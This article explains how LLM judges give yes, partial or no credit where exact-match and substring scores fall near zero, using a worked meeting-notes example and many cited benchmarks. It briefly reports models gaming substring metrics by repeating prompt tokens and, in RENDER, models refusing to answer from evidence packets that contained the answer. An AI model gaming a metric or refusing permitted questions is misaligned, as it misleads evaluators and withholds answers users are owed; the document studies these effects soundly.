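# Partial-credit scoring by an LLM judge when exact-match scores fall to near zero

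## What do exact match, substring match and an LLM judge each check?

Partial-credit scoring by an LLM judge uses a large language model (LLM) to compare each answer to an open question with a stored correct answer and label it yes, partial or no. The labels usually count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Researchers use this method on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) when the correct answers run to a sentence or a paragraph. Older scoring programs compare characters or words, and on answers of that length they can score every system near zero, even good ones.

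### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A free-form benchmark item consists of a question and a gold answer, the reference answer supplied by the benchmark's makers. A method, such as a model, a retrieval pipeline or a memory system, writes a response to the question. A scorer compares the response with the gold answer and returns a number. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), follows this layout. The example on its *Standard Scorers* documentation page has the question "What is the capital of France?", the target (gold answer) "Paris" and a scorer.

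A method's score is normally the unweighted mean of its item scores, so a method that earns 1 on 90 of 200 questions and 0 on the rest scores 0.45. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares eleven memory methods for LLM agents, uses this mean for every question-answering score it reports, whether a string comparison or a judge scored the items. The mean also works when an item can earn half a point, and the accuracy metric in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* accepts 0.5 for a partly correct answer.

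An invented item will serve as the example from here on. A method has access to a team's meeting notes and receives the question "Why did the team postpone the database migration, and what did it decide instead?" The gold answer is: "A backup restore test failed on two of five servers, so the team will fix the restore script and retry in the second week of March." Three methods respond:

- Response A: "In a trial run, restoring from backup did not work on 2 of the 5 machines. Engineers will repair the recovery script and try again in the second week of March."
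- Response B: "A backup restore test failed."
- Response C: "A security scan failed, so the team will fix the firewall rules and migrate in the first week of April."

A gives the whole gold answer in different words. B gives only the failed restore test. C is on topic but gets the cause, remedy and date wrong.

### Exact match and normalisation

Exact match gives a response 1 if it equals the gold answer after light normalisation, and 0 otherwise. The usual normalisation, which Huang and colleagues also use, puts the text in lower case, removes the articles "a", "an" and "the", removes punctuation and collapses repeated spaces, so "The Eiffel Tower." matches "eiffel tower". Some benchmarks have several gold answers for a question, and a response needs to match only one.

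After these steps, the gold answer in the migration example is "backup restore test failed on two of five servers so team will fix restore script and retry in second week of march". It has 22 words, while A normalises to 27, B to 4 and C to 16, so none can match it exactly and all three score 0. Long gold answers produce so many zeros because a response must reproduce every word in the same order to score anything.

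Normalisation doesn't make synonyms or abbreviations match. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a gold answer "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and responses such as "the FBI" and "F.B.I.". Stripping articles and punctuation turns both responses into "FBI", which still doesn't match the gold answer.

Papers also differ in how they normalize text and in what they mean by "exact match". In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) keep "a", "an" and "the" and compare the two texts as sets of words, ignoring order and repetition. Under that rule, "Arsenal beat Chelsea" is an exact match for "Chelsea beat Arsenal". They also delete punctuation, which they note may change decimals and negative numbers; for example, 3.5 becomes 35. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) use "exact match" for an even looser test, whether a gold answer appears anywhere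 in the response. Most other papers call that a substring match. "Exact match" scores from different papers are therefore not comparable without checking how each paper computes them.

### Substring match

Substring match gives 1 if the whole normalised gold answer appears unbroken in the normalised response, and 0 otherwise. It suits questions where the response may state a short fact within a longer reply. If the gold answer is "Paris", the response "The capital of France is Paris" fails exact match but passes substring match.

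With substring match, A, B and C in the migration example all score 0 again, because none of them contains the 22-word gold answer. A has the right content but not the exact string, and B is too short to contain it.

Substring match can also give undeserved credit, because a long response has more chances to contain the gold text by accident. *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in models that handle images and text, reports that substring scores inflate when a model's reasoning trace mentions the reference string. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) found that a model can game the metric somewhat on several question-answering sets by repeating many tokens from the prompt. A method that returned the full meeting notes would score 1 on the migration question if the notes contained the gold sentence.

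Some scorers accept a substring match in either direction, so a response also scores 1 when the gold answer contains it. *MemDuet* (2026) uses this rule, and so do Zhang and colleagues. On the migration item, B now scores 1 because it copies the opening words of the gold answer, while the complete paraphrase A stays at 0. The single word "March" would also score 1. String matching can therefore give scores that are too high as well as too low. On a test of tracking household spending, Zhang and colleagues' agent, before reinforcement learning, averaged 42.59% by two-way substring match, 30.45% by an LLM judge and 19.09% by exact match.

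### Token F1

Token F1 gives credit for shared words, on a scale from 0 to 1. A token here is a word of the normalised text. Let *m* be the number of words that the response and the gold answer share, counting a repeated word as often as it occurs in both. Precision is *m* divided by the number of words in the response, and recall is *m* divided by the number of words in the gold answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

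F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*m* / (response words + gold words)

When an item has several gold answers, the response's F1 score is its highest F1 against any one of them, as defined in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022).

Response A shares 11 words with the gold answer: "in", "backup", "on", "of" (twice), "will", "script", "and", "second", "week" and "march". Its F1 is therefore 2 × 11 / (27 + 22) = 22/49, or 0.45. B shares 4 words, so its F1 is 2 × 4 / (4 + 22) = 8/26, or 0.31. C shares 9, so its F1 is 2 × 9 / (16 + 22) = 18/38, or 0.47.

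| Response | Exact match | Substring match | Shared words | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, complete paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 11 of 27 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B, failed test only | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| C, on topic but wrong | 0 | 0 | 9 of 16 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Response C, which is wrong, gets the highest token F1 score. The nine words it shares with the reference are "failed", "so", "team", "will", "fix", "and", "in", "week" and "of", which mostly give the sentence its structure and include none of its facts. A loses points for writing "machines" instead of "servers" and "2" instead of "two". Another paraphrase would change these scores, and C might not always score highest, but the formula doesn't prevent it. Token F1 raises the scores from near zero, but its ranking of answers like these is unreliable.

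Even with short gold answers, token F1 depends heavily on how wordy a response is. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of a gold answer "EPA" and a response "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)". The response is correct but scores only 0.4 because just one of its four words matches the gold answer. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) measured the effect on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The paper kept the model fixed (GPT-4o-mini with the conversation in its context) and changed only the prompt that asked for the answer. Average F1 was 18.7% with one prompt, 36.1% with another and 52.9% with a prompt that asked for terse answers, a 34-point range that is larger than most publishable differences between methods.

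The same paper gives "The country is Sweden" an F1 of 0.40 against the gold answer "Sweden". That figure counts "the" as a word. The usual normalisation removes it, which raises the score to 0.50.

### The reference-based LLM judge

A reference-based LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the response and a gold answer (the reference), and checks whether the response agrees with the gold answer. Other LLM judges grade a response without a reference.

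A program pastes the three texts into a template along with grading instructions and sends the result to the judge. It then searches the judge's short written reply for the verdict and converts it into a number. In the default set-up described in UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the instructions are to reason step by step and finish with a grade of C for correct or I for incorrect, and the software takes the last grade it finds. An optional setting adds a grade, worth 0.5 by default, for answers that come close.

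Other implementations differ in what they show the judge and what they ask of it. Badshah and Sajjad ask for True or False and a brief explanation. Ho and colleagues also show the judge the passage that the question is about and six worked examples, and they tell it to accept any valid alternative to the gold answer, such as a different correct way of writing a name. Huang and colleagues show their judge only the question, the gold answer and the response. A lucky guess therefore gets full credit, since the score, as they point out, measures whether the answer is correct and not whether the method retrieved the right evidence for it.

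A competent judge should mark A correct, since replacing "servers" with "machines" doesn't change the meaning, and C incorrect, since it says "April" instead of "March". B is harder to grade because everything in it is true but it answers only half of the question. A judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect" has to overrate or underrate it. The three-level label adds "partial" for responses like B, though where partial begins and ends depends on how the judge's instructions define the labels.

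Exact match and substring match apply a fixed rule to the characters, so anyone can work out the result in advance. An LLM judge assesses meaning, and its assessment can be wrong.

### Why string scorers came first

Exact match and token F1 became standard because they suited the benchmarks of their time. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced both metrics with a reading-comprehension dataset of more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Every gold answer was a segment of the article, and the researchers asked annotators to highlight the smallest segment that answered the question. Dates, numbers, names and common noun phrases made up about 84% of the answers, and full clauses under 4%. The paper lists easier evaluation as one benefit of this design. The researchers also collected at least two more answers to each development and test question, so a response could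 match any of several answers.

The flaws in these two metrics were known by 2017, when *Quasar* used them and reported that its human testers lost points for typing "0" where the gold answer was "zero". The paper still kept both metrics because they might be meaningful for comparing systems.

That was a reasonable assumption for short answers, and later evidence supports it. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) scored nine models on 400 trivia questions. Substring matching often disagreed with human graders about individual answers, but it ranked the models in almost the same order as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. It also takes very little compute and gives the same score every time. LLM judges aren't that consistent by default. According to Inspect's documentation, their grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next.

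By the time of that 2024 study, grading with a second model was already common. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) attributes the broad adoption of judges to the mismatch between chat models' longer, more varied responses and gold answers that had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues ran a standard retrieval pipeline, which looks up relevant passages and passes them to a model, on 128 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose gold answers are mostly short names and dates. The pipeline scored 0.78% (one question) under exact match and 78.12% (100 questions) under the LLM judge. Most of the gap probably comes from correct answers inside explanatory sentences, which exact match marks wrong. Judges can be lenient, but leniency is unlikely to explain a gap of 99 questions.

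Some papers still use string scorers. *BOS Summary* (November 2026), for example, reports token F1 and exact match on a dataset of conversational questions. Many projects now combine string scorers with an LLM judge. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) runs exact match first and calls a judge only when exact match fails, which saves money on the easy cases and gives credit to correct answers that are worded differently. For BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with long free-form gold answers, it uses the judge as its main grader.

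## Why can substring scoring give every method a score near zero?

Substring match requires the output to contain the whole gold answer verbatim, so each additional word in the answer is another chance to fail. A method that gets 90% of words right will still almost always score 0 on a forty-word answer.

### How the chance of a match shrinks

Suppose the gold answer has *L* words, and a method reproduces each word in its place with probability *p*, independently of the other words. The probability of a full match is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

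P(full match) = p^L

| Words in the gold answer | p = 0.95 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 81.0% | 64.0% |
| 22 (the migration example) | 32.4% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 12.9% | 1.5% | 0.01% |

On a benchmark of 200 questions with 40-word gold answers, these three methods would get about 26, three and zero matches on average. With two-word gold answers, they would get about 181, 162 and 128.

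Real responses don't satisfy the independence assumption. A method that copies a sentence from its source gets all the words right together. If it copied the gold sentence on one question in ten and shared no words with it on the others, *p* would average 0.1 but the score would be 10%, far above what the formula predicts. (The formula becomes exact if *p* stands for the geometric mean of each word's chance of matching, given that all the words before it matched.)

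Paraphrasing makes a match even less likely, because it changes the words and often their order, and a single extra word in the middle is enough to break the match. Response A in the migration example shares only 11 of the 22 gold words, counted wherever they appear. That puts *p* at 0.5 at most, and 0.5^22 is about one in four million. A more capable model doesn't necessarily score better, because *p* measures how closely the wording agrees, and a model can give the correct answer in different words.

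### The floor effect

When scores bunch at the bottom of the scale, they no longer show real differences between methods. This is called a floor effect. The benchmark has lost its score resolution, which is its ability to distinguish small real differences from noise.

Adding questions is a poor remedy. At *p* = 0.8 and 40 words, a benchmark would need about 7,500 questions before a method could expect one match. At *p* = 0.7, it would need about 1.6 million. The few matches also come mostly from methods that quote their sources, so a larger benchmark would mainly measure quoting more precisely.

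Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used the same arithmetic in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, and Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics. If accuracy on each token rises smoothly with model size, accuracy on a whole multi-token answer stays near zero for a long stretch and then climbs steeply. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by edit distance, which counts how many tokens would have to change, the improvement looked gradual. They also found that smaller models' accuracy was above zero once they tested on many more problems. Adding problems worked for arithmetic because a program can generate as many as needed with answers a few digits long, but it is much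 harder to do with questions about meeting notes.

Methods that all score zero under exact match can differ widely under an LLM judge. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of memory systems, three of the methods score 0.00% on HotpotQA under exact match, but the judge gives them 5.47%, 11.72% and 79.69%. The third, Mem-α, scores 0.00% under exact match on all seven tasks that involve finding facts in long documents or conversations, but between 7% and 82% under the judge. On the six classification tasks, where the correct answer is a category label, its two scores never differ by more than a percentage point.

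Most of the gold answers in those retrieval tasks are short, so the likely cause is again explanatory wording around correct answers. Substring match would ignore the extra words, but it doesn't help when the gold answer itself is long.

### A benchmark with paragraphs as gold answers

In *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers staff questions at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. The system draws on logbooks, technical documents and maintenance requests. Their benchmark has 50 questions, and each of the 49 answerable ones has a paragraph as its gold answer.

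They note that a whole response almost never equals an answer of this length, and they don't report that measure. Instead, they had a language model extract a short reference answer, such as a value with its units, a device name or a command, from each gold paragraph. The model also listed aliases, which are other ways of writing the same answer. Their "exact match" score is 1 if any of these strings appears in the response, so it is a substring match against short gold answers.

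Even after that repair, their full system scored only 32.7%. A judge that decided whether each response stated the correct answer gave it 69.4%. The main results table lists 64.1% for the same system, but either figure is about double the string score. Sainju and colleagues call exact match "necessarily low" for long operational answers and warn against reading it as accuracy. One of their examples is "14.5 nC" against "14.5 nanocoulombs", which an alias list covers only if the person or model writing it includes both forms.

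### When a score near zero is real

Some scores near zero have causes other than the scorer. In *RENDER*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on the form in which a memory system presents evidence. They kept the conversation and the question fixed and changed only the text that the answering model received. The main experiments used 500 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about past conversations, and nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A response counted as correct if it contained the gold answer and didn't begin with "ABSTAIN".

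One experiment used five levels of "packet", each a structured record of the evidence. For example, a user might mention living in Boston, later mention moving to Denver, and then ask "Where do I live now?" The two lowest packets give only pointers to the relevant turns in the conversation, which the model cannot open. The word "Denver" first appears in the third packet.

| Packet | Contents | Accuracy of six models | Accuracy of the other three |
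|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Addresses of relevant turns, with warning flags | 0.2–0.5% | 0.0% |
| P1 | Addresses only | 0.2–0.6% | 0.0% |
| P2 | The resolved, current answer | 15.0–25.3% | 0.0% |
| P3 | P2 plus details of conflicting or blocked entries | 15.1–24.9% | 0.0% |
| P4 | P3 plus supporting entries | 15.2–25.3% | 0.0% |

The scores at P0 and P1 are near zero because the answer wasn't in the input. Five of the models mostly declined to answer there. A sixth, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 22% of the time and was almost never correct.

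The last column has a different explanation. GPT-5.2 Pro and two small Gemini models refused to answer from any of these packets, even when the packet contained the answer. They could answer, since they scored 45.4–53.4% when they received the facts as natural-language notes and 57.2–82.0% on a version of P2 with a shorter prompt and without the fields about blocked entries and abstaining. Something in the formal packets or their prompts triggered the refusals, but Si and colleagues don't identify what.

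An LLM judge would also have given zeros here, because a refusal is not a correct answer. The same substring scorer produced the 82.0%, so it could register success on these questions.

Si and colleagues then used a judge to rescore 31,500 responses from two other experiments. One compared the full conversation, a cut-down version with roughly the last 800 words, and the shorter version of P2. The other compared the full conversation with imitations of three kinds of memory software. The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions to accept paraphrases, reject refusals and choose "incorrect" when in doubt. Averaged over the nine models, the results were:

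| Evidence given to the model | Substring match | LLM judge | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, first experiment | 38.5% | 50.5% | 12.0 |
| Last 800 words or so | 10.3% | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| Resolved answer with short prompt | 71.4% | 84.5% | 13.1 |
| ChatGPT-style notes | 46.6% | 57.9% | 11.3 |
| LangChain-style summaries | 6.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 |
| MemGPT-style typed records | 23.0% | 34.1% | 11.1 |
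| Full conversation, second experiment | 37.8% | 50.0% | 12.2 |

The rise is 3.8 to 13.3 points in the paper's text but 3.0 to 13.1 in its table. Within each experiment, the order of the conditions stayed the same, and the two lowest scores stayed low. The last 800 words often leave out an answer from earlier in the conversation, and the LangChain-style summaries keep only the first few turns of each session, so the models in these conditions often did not receive the answer.

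Switching from substring match to the judge changed the results for individual models more than it changed the average. Under substring match, seven of the nine models did better with ChatGPT-style notes than with the full conversation. Under the judge, the advantage was statistically significant for only three models, two did significantly worse with the notes, and the other four showed no significant difference. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the advantage shrank from 15.6 points to 6.0, while for GPT-5.2 Pro, a deficit of 1.2 points grew to 8.0. The average advantage across the nine models fell only from 8.8 points to 7.9.

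### Short gold answers keep scores off the floor

Substring match usually works for answers of two or three words, as the table at the start of this section suggests it should. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about a set of documents without seeing the documents at test time. They tested on 1,000 questions from each of four sources: Amazon reviews, Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles and Reddit posts. The gold answers were short spans of text.

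Their main method, prompt distillation, averaged 88.4% under an LLM judge and 69.1% under substring match with Llama-3-8B. The gap is large, but both scores are high enough to show differences between methods. In the tests without retrieval, both scorers gave the same order on all four datasets, with prompt distillation first, ordinary supervised fine-tuning second, training on the raw text third and the untrained model last.

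Kujanpää and colleagues report that the ranking of methods held throughout, but their tables show an exception. On Reddit with retrieval, prompt distillation ranked last of three methods under the judge (77.8%) but first under substring match (68.6%). The untrained model fell from second (78.6%) to last (58.7%).

Substring match also exaggerated the benefit of retrieval. Adding retrieval to prompt distillation raised the average score by 1.6 points under the judge but by 9.0 points under substring match. Kujanpää and colleagues explain that a method given the passage can copy its wording, while a method without the passage may phrase a correct answer differently. In the formula, retrieval raised *p* but added little knowledge. Substring scores are therefore safest for comparing methods that word their answers similarly.

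*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports a similar result for token F1. Its judge, GPT-5, gave higher scores than token F1 but ranked the experimental conditions in the same order. On answerable questions, the score gap between giving a model the long document and giving it retrieved passages was wider under the judge, because token F1 had penalised two of the models for adding explanations to yes-or-no answers.

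### Matches that should not count

A substring scorer can also give credit for wrong answers and refusals, which makes low scores harder to interpret. Si and colleagues found a response where Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the "Samsung Galaxy S22", explained that it couldn't tell which device the user got first, and ended with "ABSTAIN". The response scored 1 because the gold answer was "Samsung Galaxy S22". In another response, the model answered with the Dell XPS 13 but scored 1 because it mentioned the Samsung phone further down.

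Rejecting any response that contained "ABSTAIN" lowered the average scores by less than a point. This check misses wrong answers that don't contain the word, such as the Dell one. Scores fell most for long responses about the full conversation.

Substring match also ignores negation. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models stick to or change their answers in conversation, gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which earns credit when the gold answer is Edward Hopper. Switching to an LLM judge doesn't necessarily give a better measurement, though. The researchers kept string matching as their main scorer because their judge missed the validation standard they had registered in advance.

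Two-way matching, which accepts a match in either direction, adds more false positives. The version Zhang and colleagues use ignores word boundaries, so a response of "7" would match a gold answer of 171.49. On their household-spending test, a rival system called MemAgent scores 42.50% under this rule, almost the same as the untrained agent. Under the LLM judge, MemAgent scores 40.52%, ten points above the untrained agent. The false positives seem to have hidden a real difference between the two, even though neither scored near zero.

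The effect can be much smaller. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) rescored three methods on 35,821 trivia questions after removing the reverse direction. The leading method lost 0.31 points and the other two lost 1.24 and 1.48, so its lead over the method that lost 1.24 grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points. Two-way matching had inflated the weaker methods' scores slightly more than the leader's, but it had not changed which method came first.

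### Testing for a false floor

Three simple checks can show whether a score near zero comes from the scorer or from the methods. In the first, someone who hasn't seen the methods' responses paraphrases a few dozen gold answers, at about the length the methods tend to produce, and runs the paraphrases through the scorer. If the scorer accepts a share *s* of them, a method that is right a share *a* of the time will score about *s* × *a*, ignoring false positives. With *s* at 2%, a method that is right 90% of the time scores 1.8% and one that is right half the time scores 1.0%. On 200 questions that is about four matches against two, too small a difference to choose between them. The check should also include a few deliberately wrong answers, to catch a scorer that accepts too much.

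The next check is to give each method the evidence directly, as P2 does in RENDER. If the score jumps, the scorer can credit correct answers, and the earlier failures probably came from retrieval or memory. If the score stays near zero, either the scorer rejects correct answers or the model fails to use the evidence. Some models fail by refusing to answer, as the three models in RENDER did, so it helps to count refusals separately.

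Reading a random sample of zeros settles most of the remaining questions. The reader sorts them into correct answers, partly correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and broken output. If 50 random zeros include no correct answer, correct answers probably make up less than about 6% of all the zeros. Reading can also expose faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. In *Not One Belief*, some of Llama's answers ran straight into a marker that opens another speaker's turn, and the matcher missed those answers. Scoring only the text before the marker changed 9–19% of Llama's labels in one set of answers.

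Agreement among models on an answer marked wrong can also suggest that the answer list is incomplete. During development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests models on the foundations of early reading, the researchers noticed that on some items many models gave the same valid synonym, which the answer list had left out.

### Cheaper repairs

If the paraphrase test fails, a team can sometimes fix the gold answers instead of paying for a judge on every response. Short reference answers reduce *L*, and aliases give a correct response more ways to match. For the migration question, the team could use the short reference "second week of March". Response A contains that phrase and would score 1, while B and C would score 0. The team could also check a second fact by adding "two of five", with the alias "2 of 5". Response A would match that alias after normalisation removed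 "the" from "2 of the 5 machines".

Each short reference checks only one fact, however. A response with the right date and an invented cause would still pass the date check. Alias lists also get unwieldy when answers come in many forms. *MemLens* uses a judge as its main metric partly because its gold answers include counts, currency values, dates, rankings and refusals. And when a language model extracts the references, someone still needs to check them. Sainju and colleagues extracted theirs this way and describe that validation as pending.

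Sainju and colleagues also tried a more lenient form of token F1, which slides a window about as long as the short reference along the response and keeps the best score. A long response therefore isn't penalized for the words around the answer. Their system scored 70.3% on this measure, close to its judge score. The measure also ranked all five versions of the system in the same order as the judge, but the differences among the four stronger versions were too small to establish their order with 50 questions.

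Another option is to send a judge only the responses that string scoring marks wrong, as *Self-Retrospection Distillation* does after exact match. This can raise scores but not lower them, because the judge never sees the responses that matched by accident. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on Indian financial regulations, reports this combination alongside string scoring alone and a judge that reviews every response. It treats the combined score as a sensitivity check and doesn't take the judge's verdicts as ground truth, because human reviewers found errors in them.

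## How are yes, partial and no defined, and how do they become a score?

A team using an LLM judge has to tell it what each label means. "Yes" and "no" are fairly straightforward, but "partial" has no standard definition, and published prompts differ on which incomplete or half-wrong answers it covers.

### Published definitions

*OmniMemBench* (2026) comes closest to the plain yes, partial and no scheme. It is a benchmark of questions about long conversations that include images, audio and video, and its judge, the language model GLM-5.2, gives most answers 1, 0.5 or 0. (Summaries get fact-by-fact grading instead.)

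The Answer Accuracy metric in RAGAS, a software library for evaluating retrieval systems, scores responses 4, 2 or 0. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) used the metric to compare 54 judges with human graders, who scored the same responses 1, 0.5 or 0.

*Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng et al., 2026) tests a memory system for chat agents using four labels (correct, partially correct, incorrect and insufficient), of which only "correct" earns credit.

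| Scheme | Top label | Middle label | Bottom label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniMemBench* | 1: accurate, with all the key information in the gold answer | 0.5: has the main concept but misses important details, or is partly correct | 0: contradicts the gold answer, is factually wrong or doesn't address the question |
| RAGAS Answer Accuracy | 4: exact alignment with the gold answer | 2: partial alignment | 0: no alignment |
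| Human graders in Han and colleagues | 1: fully addresses the question | 0.5: partial coverage | 0: failure or factual conflict |
| Cai and colleagues | Correct: clearly matches the core fact | Partially correct: relevant but incomplete (no credit) | Incorrect: wrong, contradictory or unrelated. Insufficient: too vague, evasive or unverifiable |

The RAGAS metric rates each response twice, using two prompts that present the question, the response and the gold answer in different orders. This reduces the effect of any tendency to favour a text because of its position. The program divides each rating by 4 and averages the two:

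Answer Accuracy = (rating 1 / 4 + rating 2 / 4) / 2

The result can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, although each rating has only three levels. A score of 0.25 or 0.75 always means that the two ratings differed, but 0.5 can come from two ratings of 2 or from a 4 and a 0. For response B in the migration example, which gives only the failed restore test, two ratings of 2 would be reasonable. A 4 and a 0 would produce the same score but would mean that the judge's verdict depends on the order of the texts. Both ratings are therefore worth keeping along with the score.

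Cai and colleagues define "insufficient" in their paper, but the prompt they print only lists it as a permitted verdict, so the judge has no stated boundary between "partially correct" and "insufficient". This doesn't affect their accuracy figures, because both labels score zero, but it would matter if someone reused the prompt and gave partially correct answers half a point.

### A binary judge also has to place partial answers

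A judge without a middle label has to mark incomplete answers such as B as either right or wrong, and three published prompts each do this differently.

*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) tells the judge to be generous and to count an answer as correct if it touches on the same topic or date as the gold answer. This protocol follows earlier memory research, including work on the memory system Mem0. *MemFlow* (Chen, Li and Wang, 2026) tells the judge to be lenient on phrasing but strict on facts, and to accept partial matches "if the key information is present". *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of questions about scientific papers, has the strictest rules of the three. Its judges must reject a response that omits required information, contradicts the gold answer, adds a substantive error or fails to answer the question. Five models judge each response, and the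 majority decides.

The next table applies all these instructions to the three responses from the migration example. A is the complete paraphrase, B gives only the failed restore test, and C has the wrong cause, remedy and date. The entries follow the wording of the instructions, but a real judge might decide differently.

| Instructions | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniMemBench* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
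| RAGAS Answer Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cai and colleagues | 1 | 0 (partially correct) | 0 |
| Yan and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A passes under every rubric. B can score anywhere from 0 to 1, and under the MemFlow prompt its score depends on whether the judge counts the failed test alone as the key information. C should fail under every rubric, but it is about the postponed migration, so a judge that took the *Memory-R2* instruction literally could accept it.

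Cai and colleagues argue that binary grading tends to be too permissive for memory questions, because a vague answer can pass if it overlaps with the gold answer. This is a fair criticism of the generous prompt, but it applies much less to the SciEGQA prompt, which is also binary and would reject B.

These differences matter a lot when exact match is near zero. In the MemFlow experiments, every system scored between 0.07% and 5.1% on exact match but between 9.6% and 74.3% with the judge, so almost all of the reported accuracy depends on what the judge accepts as a match. On the LoCoMo conversation benchmark, *Memory-R2* reports 81.0% and MemFlow reports 51.2%, both with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The two systems use different models and the papers test different sets of questions, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the prompts. A reader who saw only the two percentages, each labelled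 "LLM-as-a-judge", would not know that the prompts differed.

### Boundary cases that a prompt has to settle

Suppose a response to the migration question gives the failed test, the repair and the new date but leaves out "on two of five servers". It fully answers the question but omits part of the gold answer. The human graders in Han and colleagues would probably give it 1, since their definition refers to the question. Cai and colleagues would probably accept it too, because it has the core fact. The full *OmniMemBench* prompt could support either 1, which is for responses with all the "core information", or 0.5, which is for those missing "key supporting details". A prompt can settle this with a rule on whether a missing detail counts when the question didn't ask for it. Without such a rule, benchmarks with longer gold answers will produce more partial labels simply because there is more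 to leave out.

A correct answer with a wrong addition is harder to score. For example, a response might give the whole gold answer but add that the team has hired a contractor, which the meeting notes never mention. The *OmniMemBench* prompt gives 0.5 to correct information mixed with "minor hallucinations". Cai and colleagues allow extra details unless they conflict with the gold answer, so the response would get full credit. Their rule is less strict but easier to apply. None of these judges receives the meeting notes, so they cannot detect that the contractor is invented. Chen and colleagues give a similar example from their own data, where the gold answer is "GPS system not functioning correctly" and the response is "GPS system malfunction on March 22, 2023". They call the response clearly correct, but nothing in the gold answer confirms the date. If invented additions matter, the judge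 also needs the source text.

The *OmniMemBench* prompt also gives 0.5 for "unnecessary filler" but 1 for additional details that don't contradict the gold answer. The same extra sentence could fit either description. If the judge lowered 10 of a wordy method's 100 answers from 1 to 0.5 for filler, the method would lose five percentage points because of its style. It is safer to ignore harmless extra text or to measure length separately.

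Rubrics also differ on vague answers. "A technical problem came up, so they put it off" is true but nearly useless. *OmniMemBench* gives 0.5 to a vague response that has the main idea and 0 to one that misses the central point entirely. Its separate instructions for grading summaries give no credit for vague mentions. Cai and colleagues would class the answer as "insufficient", while under the *Memory-R2* prompt it would probably pass because it is on the right topic. A rubric could require a partial answer to include at least one specific fact from the gold answer, which B does and the vague answer does not.

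Outright contradictions such as C are easy to grade. Grading is harder when a response contradicts only part of the answer, as when it gives the right cause and repair but says April instead of March. Under the *OmniMemBench* prompt, this response could get 0 for contradicting the gold answer or 0.5 for having correct core information with a minor error. The rules for the benchmark's human graders overlap in the same way, with 0.5 for "partially incorrect details" and 0 for contradicting the reference. A prompt has to specify which rule takes precedence. It could require "no" whenever a response gets wrong something the question asked for. It could instead reserve "no" for responses with nothing right in them, but then harmless omissions and misleading dates would both count as "partial" and get the same score.

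*OmniMemBench* has clear rules for yes-or-no questions. A wrong choice scores 0, and a right choice with flawed reasoning or a lot of uncertainty scores 0.5.

A refusal such as "The notes don't say" earns nothing under any of these schemes when the question has an answer, but it should earn full credit when the question has none. The gold answer must therefore indicate which case applies. *OmniMemBench* has a category of questions where refusing is correct, and a simple method that keeps only the most recent conversation scores 0.958 on it. The same method scores 0.078 on questions about a single fact, because it has usually discarded that fact. On the benchmark's questions with false premises, a response gets 1 for clearly rejecting the premise, 0.5 for expressing doubt but answering anyway, and 0 for making up an answer.

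When a question does have an answer, a refusal and a confident error both score 0, so a method loses nothing by guessing. Benchmark makers can discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, a method with 50 correct and 50 wrong answers scores 0, while one with 50 correct answers and 50 refusals still scores 50%. This requires a separate label for refusals, because the "insufficient" label also covers vague answers.

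A response may offer several alternatives, such as "It was either a failed restore test or a failed security scan." Only Cai and colleagues have a rule for this case. Their judge must mark a response incorrect if it contains both correct claims and incorrect claims that conflict with the correct ones. Otherwise, a method could list every plausible date and get credit for the right one. The rule shouldn't apply where the benchmark accepts several answers, since any one of them is enough.

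### Should the judge return a word or a number?

*OmniMemBench* and RAGAS ask the judge for a number, while Cai and colleagues ask for a word. Two 2026 studies found that the choice of numbers can change a judge's scores even when the criteria stay the same.

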